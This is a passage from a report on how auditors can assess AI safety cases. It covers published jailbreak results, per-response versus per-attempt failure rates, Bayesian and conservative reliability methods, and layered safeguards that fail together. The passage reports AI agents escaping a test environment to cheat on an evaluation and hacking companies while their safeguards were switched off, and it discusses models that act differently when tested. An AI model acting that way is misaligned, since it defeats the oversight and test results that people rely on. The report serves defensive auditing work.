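An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a filter will be off 5% of the time just because someone had shut off the sprinklers in about 5% of fires. But a developer that has never measured how often its filter is off has no good reason to claim a much lower figure.

Hourly tests reveal little about whether attackers can bypass a filter. The filter can block the test request every time and still let through a harmful request with new wording. The formula doesn't help either, because it assumes that faults arrive at random, while attackers search for weaknesses and may not disclose the ones they find.

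Cryptography is a better guide to bypass, provided the auditor uses the right unit. Bernstein's rates are per design, so the equivalent for a filter is the chance that somebody finds a general way around it during the period the safety case covers, not the share of harmful requests that get through.

A developer that replaces its filter every six months always has a filter in its first year. Researchers broke about 30% of the submissions to NIST's competition in their first year. That rate is only a rough guide to filters. It may be too high, because a retrained filter isn't an entirely new design and Bernstein's definition includes attacks that nobody could carry out. But a method that defeated the old filter may also work on the new one, and a filter's security doesn't rest on a hard mathematical problem. AI has also made attackers faster since most of those breaks. The 30% figure is probably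 too low for a new filter that faces skilled attackers, though the cryptographic record can't confirm this.

Given the record of unfixed flaws, the auditor can ask the developer for every reported way past its safeguards, with the dates of the report and any fix, and then calculate what share remained open after 30 or 90 days. Counting only reports at least that old avoids the problem with the 88% figure.

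Figures of this kind from the developer are better evidence than any rate from another industry. Chambers lists sources of data on human reliability in order of preference: records of the same process at the same site, records from similar processes and other sites, predictions from a recognised method, and unsupported generic figures. By that standard, six months of logs showing every hour that a filter was off are much better evidence of lapses than decades of sprinkler data. Going six months without a known bypass is much weaker evidence, because HAWK went more than three years without a successful attack.

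## Failure records of AI safeguards

Since 2024, governments and research groups have repeatedly tried to get past the safeguards on leading AI models and published the results. These results are the closest comparison for a new AI filter, but each group defines failure differently. Nearly all the results concern bypass, and the evidence on lapse comes mainly from a few incidents in 2026 in which AI models broke into other companies' systems during internal tests.

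### One set of attacks, four models

In June and July 2026, the non-profit research group FAR.AI ran the same attacks against the flagship models of four developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable ways past a model's safeguards. An attack counted as universal if it drew usable answers to at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The team assembled 1,000 attacks at random, mostly from publicly available techniques, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

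| Model | Random attacks that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert's attacks that were universal (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and searches at random, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The $14,000 figure, from FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a lower bound. FAR.AI also warns that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety".

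Even when none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share that would work could be as high as 0.3%, the top of a 95% confidence interval. If it were 0.1%, a search of 1,000 attacks would find nothing about 37% of the time, while a search of 5,000 would almost certainly find something. The expert's 500 failed attacks make it less likely that random search missed attacks that work, since the expert did far better than random search against the two weaker models.

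An attacker may also need much less than a universal jailbreak. An attack that works on half the requests would not count in this test, but it could still give someone the one answer they needed.

The scoring probably missed some successes too. Timm and colleagues had a language model judge the answers and compared its verdicts with human ones on 600 answers. The model wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it missed successes at the same rate for every attack, an attack that worked every time would score only about 76%, barely enough to pass. Hundreds of attacks passed, so the miss rate probably varied between attacks, but the counts for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are still more likely too low than too high.

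A bigger limitation is that the team left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Defences have often held until somebody tried a new kind of attack. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 published classifier defences they examined. In 2025 a new attack succeeded 71% of the time against layered filters that had stopped every conventional attack.

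A model's overall result can hide large differences between subjects. Grok 4.5 did worst of the four models overall, yet none of the expert's attacks on it was universal for biological threats, compared with ten for Grok 4.3, the previous version. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. An auditor checking a claim about biological weapons should therefore ask for the biological result rather than the total.

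Low-effort testing, such as random attacks, can at least show the auditor which subjects have the weakest safeguards. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, random attacks and the expert's attacks produced similar rankings of subjects by safeguard weakness (a rank correlation of 0.93). But the expert found many more ways past the safeguards, so random attacks alone made them look stronger than they were.

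### Covert tests for the US Congress

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested the four most-used AI platforms: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These tests were closer to what a determined amateur might attempt. Investigators asked two of the platforms, chosen at random, for plans for a homemade bomb that would cause mass casualties, and asked the other two for plans for an attack on the electrical grid.

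Each of the four platforms took less than 12 hours to produce information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The safeguards reacted every time, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques.

The failure rate depends on whether it is counted per response or per attempt to get a plan. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the GAO report, reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and told GAO that three fell short of its current policy. The failure rate is therefore 0.9% per response, but one out of one per attempt. Both figures can be correct, because a person can build a dangerous plan largely from answers that seem acceptable individually. A safety case claiming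 that safeguards stop people from getting such plans needs the rate per attempt.

GAO chose the platforms by how many people use them, so it didn't pick easy targets. Brinsa also reports that GAO had decided to end any test after 24 working hours without a result, so investigators could not keep trying until they got past every platform's safeguards. The tests are strong evidence that a persistent person could get past the leading safeguards in spring 2026. But they can't show which platform was hardest to get past, because investigators made only one attempt per platform and GAO hid which platform gave which result.

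The safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT failed in GAO's tests but held in FAR.AI's a few months later. Newer model versions may explain part of the difference, although FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The standards also differed. GAO's investigators needed only one plan and could change their approach as they went, whereas FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance and each had to work on most of the requests in a subject. Brinsa's account fits this explanation, since GAO's prewritten prompts failed on all four platforms.

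A developer can cite FAR.AI's result to support a claim that low-effort, ready-made attacks rarely work, but GAO's result counts against a claim that a persistent person won't get a usable plan.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how much expert time it takes to get past a model's safeguards. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But they were becoming harder to find. For biological misuse, finding one took 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier.

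In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's red team put the two times at about ten minutes and more than seven hours. Seven hours is still only one working day for one expert. The newer safeguards would stop many casual attackers, but not a small team that worked for a week.

The improvement was also narrow. On a single model, the red team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards for a limited set of biological requests, but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. The speaker credited the gains to companies' targeted investment, for example in separate classifiers, rather than to models becoming more capable. If that's right, a new model won't necessarily have better safeguards than its predecessor, which is consistent with Grok 4.5's mixed results.

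More recent results are similar. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in the spring the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT. Comparing this with the seven-hour result doesn't show that progress has stopped, because the models and the subjects were different.

Hours of expert time may also be becoming a poorer measure of how hard safeguards are to break. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated attacks may need more computing power but far less human skill. FAR.AI left this technique out of its July tests, so the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show whether those models would have withstood it.

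### Safeguards that were switched off

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation. In the Fortune article *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI described its safeguards during the test as "intentionally not enabled". OpenAI's monitoring also failed to flag the agents' activity. Anthropic similarly admitted that its Claude models were running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

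Developers can have good reasons to switch a safeguard off, as building managers do when they shut off sprinklers for maintenance. For AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers turned off the model's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt without them. They also simulated every action, so the model could not harm anyone. OpenAI, by contrast, was relying on its test environment to contain the models, and they got out.

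An auditor would have to classify the parts of the Hugging Face incident separately. The monitoring failure looks like a failure on demand. The missing safeguards count as a lapse only if the safety case assumed they would be on during internal tests. If the case covered only public use, its scope was too narrow, and even a perfect record on the public product would not measure the danger from internal tests.

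These incidents may reflect a wider practice. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" on some models inside the companies. Chan thought this might have contributed to recent incidents but did not name a specific one. In 2026, outside testers also found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

None of this gives a base rate. AISI's page on GPT-6 Astra links to reports of unsanctioned hacking during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI itself, but calculating a rate would also require the number of tests that ran without safeguards and did no harm. It would be more useful for developers to calculate from their logs the share of internal use, in hours or tasks, during which each safeguard was on. They could then detect a lapse before anything went wrong.

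### The results side by side

In this table, a system "lost" if testers got what they had set out to get.

| What was tested | Number tested | Number lost | Conditions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that AISI tested | No total given | All | Experts searched for universal jailbreaks | To December 2025 |
| Most-used AI platforms (GAO) | 4 | 4 | One attack scenario each, under 12 hours | Spring 2026 |
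| Newest ChatGPT (The Star) | 1 | 1 | Experts sought hacking tips, about six hours | Reported May 2026 |
| Flagship models (Timm and colleagues) | 4 | 2 | 1,500 fixed attacks, none that adapted | June–July 2026 |
| Earlier versions (Timm and colleagues) | 3 | 1 | The same attacks | June–July 2026 |
| Internal tests without public safeguards (Gioino) | Unknown | Break-ins by models from 2 companies | Incidents, not planned tests of safeguards | Disclosed July 2026 |

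Adding up the columns would produce a meaningless average because GAO's four losses and FAR.AI's two measure different things, and some product families appear in several rows. The planned tests differ mainly in how freely the testers could adapt. Every system lost when people could adjust their approach, while most withstood fixed attacks. That comparison rests on few systems and mixes dates and targets, but it agrees with the history of broken defences.

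### What distorts the record

Testers look for weaknesses, so their results greatly overstate how often an ordinary user would get a dangerous answer. Attackers look for weaknesses too, so the results are a much better guide to whether an attacker could bypass the safeguards. The testers' skill could bias the record in either direction. AISI's experts are probably better at bypassing safeguards than most criminals, but GAO's investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI and still succeeded. FAR.AI gives the result for every model in its comparison, which partly avoids the bias towards publishing successful attacks.

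Companies' disclosures have a different bias. The public can count break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies acknowledged them. A company with no known incidents may have safer systems, or it may have looked less carefully or disclosed less. An auditor who ranked developers by disclosed incidents would penalise the more open ones, at least until incident-reporting laws produce fuller records.

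Data on real misuse are even patchier. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that hundreds of users had begun asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it the previous summer. Experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. To calculate a failure rate, we would need to know how many such requests ChatGPT refused and how many it answered, and OpenAI is best placed to count them. The bans also show that a developer may catch a user after the filter has failed, though the user already has the answer by then.

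Developers replace safeguards so quickly that most published results apply to an older version. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June and its successor two weeks later. It also sent developers an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses. AISI says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards in 2025 revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, which it helped to fix. Past failures and successes are both less reliable guides to today's product, because an update can fix old weaknesses or open new ones.

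*Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's account of its tests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that the developer of an open-weight model can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. A published bypass of the model's safeguards will keep working on those copies indefinitely, so an auditor should treat even an old bypass as current.

Bypassing a safeguard does not by itself cause a catastrophe. SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said the answers reflected public information and didn't enable real-world harm. Experts also said a biological attack would still take significant expertise. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant to the request, but did not directly assess their accuracy or how much they would help an attacker.

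The companies' reply is only partly convincing. GAO agreed that the information in its tests wasn't new, but found that the platforms had turned it into viable plans within hours, work that might otherwise have taken weeks or months. Saving that time could matter a great deal to someone with little skill or patience.

For an audit, the failure rate belongs at one step of a longer calculation:

Expected successful attacks = people who try × chance each gets past the safeguard × chance the answers supply what they lacked × chance the rest of the attack works

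Setting the bypass term to 100% removes the risk reduction that the developer claims for the safeguard, although an attack still isn't certain, because the other terms may be small. If a developer claims that a filter cuts the risk a hundredfold, but anyone who persists for a day can get past it, the filter reduces the risk only from people who give up sooner. The developer would then need evidence about how many attackers give up that soon.

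### Whether the older record is too pessimistic

In May 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute found four of the most-used chatbots "highly vulnerable" to basic attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. Two years later, 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A base rate from 2024 is therefore too pessimistic for a safety case about low-effort, well-known attacks on either of these models.

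That improvement doesn't extend to every developer. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were current flagship models when FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for both, at less than $300 each. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards came from more than a year of work on layered defences. An auditor should therefore not apply a general discount for the year of release. A developer that wants credit for the improvement should have to show that its own safeguards have improved in the subject the safety case covers.

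The case for discarding the older record is much weaker for persistent or expert attackers. They need more time than before, but they still usually get past the safeguards. The 40-fold increase comes from one pair of models and one subject, so it is evidence that large improvements are possible but doesn't establish the usual rate of progress. GAO's tests were more recent, and their results were unfavorable for all four platforms. Attackers have also improved, as AISI's automated technique shows.

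Almost any safeguard will fail if skilled people attack it for long enough, which is another reason to measure failures by the effort they took. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break would probably deter many more people than one that takes ten minutes. An auditor can ask what share of comparable systems withstood 10, 100 or 1,000 hours of skilled attack, with and without automated tools, and compare that with the effort the developer expects from attackers.

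The published results mostly cover the low end of that scale. Twelve hours was enough in each of GAO's tests, and the longest time reported for AISI's testers was about one working day. A developer who expects an attacker to spend months needs much longer tests, and a pass in FAR.AI's comparison can't replace them.

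## Combining failure records with the evidence in the case

Suppose a safety case claims that a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000, while earlier filters of the same kind missed one in five. An auditor who used the earlier rate would ignore what the developer had learned about its own filter, while one who used the developer's figure would be assuming that the developer had avoided whatever went wrong with the earlier filters. The right estimate depends on how likely the safety case's argument is to be wrong, how many claims have to hold, how good the tests were and whether safeguards can fail together. Most of the difficulty is in choosing numbers for these factors, since the arithmetic is easy.

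### The chance that the argument is wrong

When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes that the report's own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, correct for this with a standard formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

- P(X) is the probability that the catastrophe, X, happens.
- P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound.
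- P(not A) is the probability that the argument has a serious flaw, so it equals 1 − P(A).
- P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the report.
- P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

In their example, the argument looks very solid, so they give it a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. They think the catastrophe is unlikely even then, and put that at one in 1,000 too:

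P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so they looked at other kinds of work. One statistical model suggested that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong drug dose about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results had errors, and audits found errors in around 88% of working spreadsheets. Many of these errors wouldn't overturn a conclusion, so an auditor can't put the rates straight into the formula. But the rates suggest that one in 1,000 is a low estimate for a long argument.

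A closer example is the safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. Physicists had estimated that the risk of it producing matter that would destroy the Earth was less than two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the argument wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, since nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, which is why the formula includes P(X|not A) as well as P(not A).

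An argument can be unsound even if its arithmetic is correct. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend assessing an argument's theory, model and calculations separately.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed argument can overstate a risk as well as understate it. But when the reported risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion and could be higher by far more, so nearly any plausible value of P(X|not A) raises the total. The possibility of overstatement matters much more for ordinary failure rates. If a developer says that its filter misses 10% of requests, a mistake could easily have made the filter look worse than it is.

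Another objection is that the method could be used to rule out any activity. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Ord used it at a conference in 2008 to argue against switching on the Large Hadron Collider. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano objected that anyone could attach the same one in 1,000 chance to any activity. Ord answered that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten human survival. That explains when the correction is worth making, but not why it wouldn't rule out harmless activities. The paper gives a better answer, which is that nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel out.

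Mangano's objection does expose a weakness, because the result depends on P(X|not A), and for the collider nobody had a good way to estimate it. An auditor of a filter is better off, because the base rate gives a rough idea of what to expect if the developer's argument fails. Suppose the auditor gives the argument a 90% chance of being sound:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

That is about 21 times the developer's figure. The base rate may be too low here, since it includes filters whose developers had argued soundly. The 10% should cover only flaws big enough to change the estimate. Every fuel-tank study used figures its analysts hadn't justified, yet most of the companies reached a sensible decision.

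### Confidence across many claims

An argument with more claims has more places for a flaw. Barrett and colleagues got their figure of 99.3% confidence in each of seven components, for 95% overall, from two methods in Assurance 2.0 that gave almost the same answer:

- Product: P(C) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- Sum of doubts: P(C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

Here C is the claim that the components support, *n* is the number of components that must all hold, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities of holding. The product is correct only if the components are independent, but the sum of doubts gives a minimum however they are related.

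Overall confidence falls sharply when confidence in the components is lower. When Barrett and colleagues tried component values between 60% and 90%, the product was 17% and the sum of doubts gave a minimum of zero. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, show that confidence also falls as an argument gets deeper. If every claim rests on four others and confidence in each claim at the bottom is 99%, confidence is 96% one level up, 85% at the second level, about 50% at the third and below 8% at the fourth.

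Taken literally, these numbers would imply that modern aircraft are unsafe, despite their excellent safety record. A more thorough developer would also score worse, because each extra claim lowers the total, even if it states an assumption the argument already relied on. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use such totals to compare arguments and find weak points, and are wary of the absolute values. That seems right for an audit too, since an auditor can change one component at a time and see which changes affect the total most.

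The calculation is different when a developer has several arguments and needs only one of them to be right. The later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider had this structure, with each argument covering the possibility that the previous one was wrong. The first argument was that any tiny black holes would quickly decay. The second was that if they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. The third was that if they were both stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter.

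Two independent arguments that each justify 90% confidence would together leave a doubt of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But suppose both rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false. Each argument then has about a 5.3% chance of failing for its own reasons, and the remaining doubt is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

The second argument has only halved the doubt. An AI developer could face this problem if it argues both that its model lacks a dangerous ability and that monitoring would catch any attempt to use it. Both arguments may fail if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. Claims can also be linked because they depend on the same people or budget. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team might handle monitoring, revise the safety case and take the model offline.

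Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a safety system with one argument from testing and another from formal verification, a mathematical check of the system against its specification. In one plausible example, adding the second argument cut the doubt to a third of its earlier level. In others, a second argument that fully supported the claim reduced confidence in it. This might happen, for example, if a suspiciously perfect result makes people doubt the specification behind both arguments. They don't say how often this happens in practice, but they regard real independence between arguments as "extremely elusive". An auditor should therefore give a second argument full credit only if its evidence, assumptions and authors all differ from those of the first.

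### Updating a base rate with tests

To combine a base rate with test results, the auditor can treat the base rate as though it came from a small number of earlier trials. Statisticians write this as Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the number of imagined failures and *b* the number of imagined successes. After *n* new trials with *k* failures:

Estimated failure rate = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

Beta(4, 16) stands for four failures in 20 trials, so it has a mean of 20%. If the new filter then has no failures in 30 comparable trials, the estimate falls to 4/50, or 8%. If the trials are only partly comparable and the auditor counts each as half a trial, it falls to 4/35, or about 11%.

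These figures are averages, so the true rate could be higher. Even with full credit for the 30 trials, there is about a 5% chance that it is above 15%. It would take 380 clean trials to bring the average down to 1%, and 3,980 to bring it down to the developer's figure of one in 1,000.

The total of *a* and *b* determines how much weight the base rate gets against new evidence. It should depend on how much miss rates differ between filters rather than on the number of trials in the record, because trials of other filters are weaker evidence about this filter than its own trials would be. Beta(4, 16) represents a class in which most miss rates fall between about 6% and 40%. If earlier filters had all had miss rates close to 20%, the total should be larger, and 30 clean trials would change the estimate less.

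Counting a trial as half is a judgement, and half may be too high. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), self-driving cars move to a different operating environment, and 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment provide about as much evidence as 120 from the new one, or roughly an eighth each. That ratio depends on the example's assumptions, so an auditor shouldn't copy it, but the example shows that an old test can lose most of its value when conditions change.

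### What zero failures can support

Three hundred trials without a failure may look like strong evidence for a rate of one in 1,000. In fact they support only a claim of "below about 1%". If the true rate were 1%, the chance of a clean result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

At a rate much above 1%, a clean result would be unlikely. But it would happen 22% of the time at a rate of 0.5%, and 74% of the time at 0.1%, so the test barely distinguishes these rates. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* operations without a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the complication rate is about 3/*n*.

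Testing for rarer harms takes far more trials. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known set of harmful requests called AdvBench. That result is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it is hardly any evidence for the lower rate in the second comparison.

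The rule of three also assumes that the developer decided on the number of trials in advance. A developer that keeps repeating a 300-trial test until every result is clean will eventually succeed by luck. If a filter misses 1% of requests, 14 separate runs of 300 give about an even chance of at least one clean run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem when estimating a related quantity, the chance that the next session will reveal a previously unseen kind of failure. Its method updates an upper limit on that chance after every session, and the developer can stop as soon as the limit is low enough. In its basic form, the method needs sessions drawn at random from real use.

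Red-team attempts are not a random sample, because testers pick requests that they expect to work, learn from each failure and try variations on whatever came close. Three hundred rewordings of one trick may provide little more evidence than a single trial. But prompts that look equivalent may not be. In an experiment in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), rewording a harmful request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Attackers will look for the wording that works best, so their success rate could be far higher than the average over the testers' prompts.

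It usually makes more sense to treat a whole red-team campaign as one trial. Kaur's analysis shows that the value of a clean campaign depends on how well it separates weak safeguards from strong ones. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign breaks a weak filter, and q₀ the chance that it breaks a strong one. When a campaign fails to break the filter, the auditor multiplies the odds that the filter is weak by:

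(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose 80% of comparable filters are weak, so the odds that this one is weak are 4 to 1. If the campaign breaks 90% of weak filters and 10% of strong ones, a clean result multiplies those odds by 1/9, and the chance that this filter is weak falls to 31%. If the campaign breaks 85% of strong filters instead of 10%, the chance falls only to 73%. The developer can estimate q₁, the chance that the campaign breaks a weak filter, by running the same campaign against filters with known weaknesses. FAR.AI did something similar in its comparison, where its attacks got past two flagship models and failed against the other two.

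### When nobody can justify a full prior

Beta(4, 16) gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and few auditors could defend all of them. This matters most when the tests find no failures, because the result then depends heavily on the starting assumptions, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence justifies, such as 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 2,000. The method then finds the worst result consistent with that statement.

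Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give this limit before any testing:

Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand = x + y − xy

Here *y* is the failure rate the assessor claims, and *x* is the chance that the true rate is higher. In the worst case, the system fails every time with probability *x* and otherwise fails at exactly the rate *y*. With *y* at 0.0005 and *x* at 0.01, the limit is 0.0105, about 20 times the claimed rate, and most of it comes from the 1% doubt.

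A short test lowers the limit a great deal because it rules out a system that always fails. After 50 demands without a failure, Bishop and colleagues' limit drops to 0.00057. But if earlier claims of this kind had proved right only 80% of the time, the auditor should set *x* to 0.2, and the limit after the same 50 demands would be about 0.0022, nearly four times as high. The method is conservative only about what the assessor doesn't specify, so if the assessor's stated confidence is too high, the result will be too optimistic.

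It also requires tests that represent real use and a checker that detects every failure. Those conditions are plausible for a reactor's shutdown system but much less so for a filter that hasn't yet faced real attackers. Developers can partly address this by releasing a system in stages, so that safe operation at one stage supports a wider release at the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this approach for self-driving cars. Each stage would provide useful evidence about a filter only if people had tried to get past the filter and the developer could tell when they succeeded.

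An audit can also be too cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several rule-of-three limits makes the result more pessimistic than any one of them. If the auditor's best estimate is 0.2% and the upper limit is 1%, it is better to report both than to present the limit as the estimate.

### Safeguards that fail together

Many safety cases rely on layers, such as a model trained to refuse, a filter on its answers and a team that watches for misuse. If each layer fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million (0.01³). Engineers often allow for common-cause failures by assuming that a fixed share of each layer's failures affects every layer at once:

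Chance that all three fail = βp + [(1 − β)p]³

Here *p* is the chance that a given layer fails on a demand, and β (beta) is the share of its failures that it has in common with the others. With *p* at 0.01 and β at 5%:

0.05 × 0.01 + 0.0095³ ≈ 0.0005

That is about one in 2,000, or 500 times the figure for independent layers. Almost all of it comes from the first term, so a fourth layer with the same shared weakness would make practically no difference.

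| Share of failures in common (β) | Chance that all three layers fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 20% | About 1 in 500 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |

The 5% is only an illustration, and the share could be much higher for AI safeguards, especially if the layers are built on the same model. Attackers also look for inputs that get past every layer, a problem that doesn't arise with mechanical wear. A developer can measure part of the overlap by collecting attacks that beat one layer, switching that layer off, and running the same attacks against the others. If the developer has never done this, the auditor should calculate the result for several values of β and check whether the safety case still holds at the higher ones.

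### When the case's own evidence should win

The base rate is a starting point, and enough good evidence should outweigh it. This is easiest for lapses. Suppose the auditor starts with Beta(1, 19), which gives a 5% chance that a filter is off when someone needs it. The developer then checks the filter at 1,000 random moments over six months and finds it off once. The estimate falls to 2/1,020, or about 0.2%. Starting from Beta(4, 16), a 20% chance, would give about 0.5%, so the choice of reference class makes little difference after the checks.

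In one case from the nuclear industry, test evidence was strong enough to support a claim by itself. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts assessing the Sizewell B reactor in Britain could not agree that its protection software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Regulators accepted one in 1,000 instead, partly because a simpler backup system could provide more of the protection. Extensive later tests under realistic operating conditions supported the one in 1,000 figure with high confidence. Showing that rate with 99% confidence takes 4,602 demands without a failure.

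Developers will rarely have thousands of realistic bypass trials, so they may need to show that they have removed the cause of earlier failures. Suppose half of the successful attacks on earlier filters used encoded requests, and the new filter decodes text before checking it. If tests confirm that the decoding works, the auditor could reasonably cut the base rate from 20% to 10%. Saying that the new filter is "more advanced" would not justify any cut, since developers could probably have said the same of the filters that failed.

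Evidence against safety should change the assessment faster than evidence for it because, as Kaur notes, one harmful answer that testers can reproduce proves that a model can give it, while no number of clean results proves that it can't. If a tester finds a repeatable way past the filter, the developer has to fix the problem and test again, even with a favourable base rate or 10,000 clean results.

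### How a false calculation shows itself

A calculation can be wrong even when every step looks reasonable. In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 published methods and found examples where nine gave implausible answers. They found these examples by changing the inputs in ways that should have an obvious effect, and an auditor can test a calculation the same way.

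One way to test a method for combining evidence is to replace a piece of evidence with a bad result and see how much the score changes. Graydon and Holloway did this with an argument covering 21 hazards. When they replaced the evidence on one hazard with a strongly negative result, the method's score for the whole argument fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because good evidence about the other hazards offset the bad result. A real system with one uncontrolled hazard could be lethal even if its engineers had controlled the other 20.

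Describing the same system differently can also change the score. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the hazards into one, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.08, although the system and what was known about it had not changed. A developer using that method could improve its score by splitting hazards into smaller ones.

The auditor can also test a method by setting an important input to an absurd value. Graydon and Holloway did this with another method, cutting confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%. Confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%, which is too high for anyone who distrusted the hazard list that much.

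These checks reveal faults in the method, but they can all miss bad inputs. To catch those, Ord and colleagues suggest comparing the calculation's predictions with smaller, more frequent events. If a model of a developer's safeguards predicts one minor breach every ten years, but the incident log shows three in the past six months, the model's estimate for severe breaches is probably wrong too.

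## Limiting what a safety case may claim

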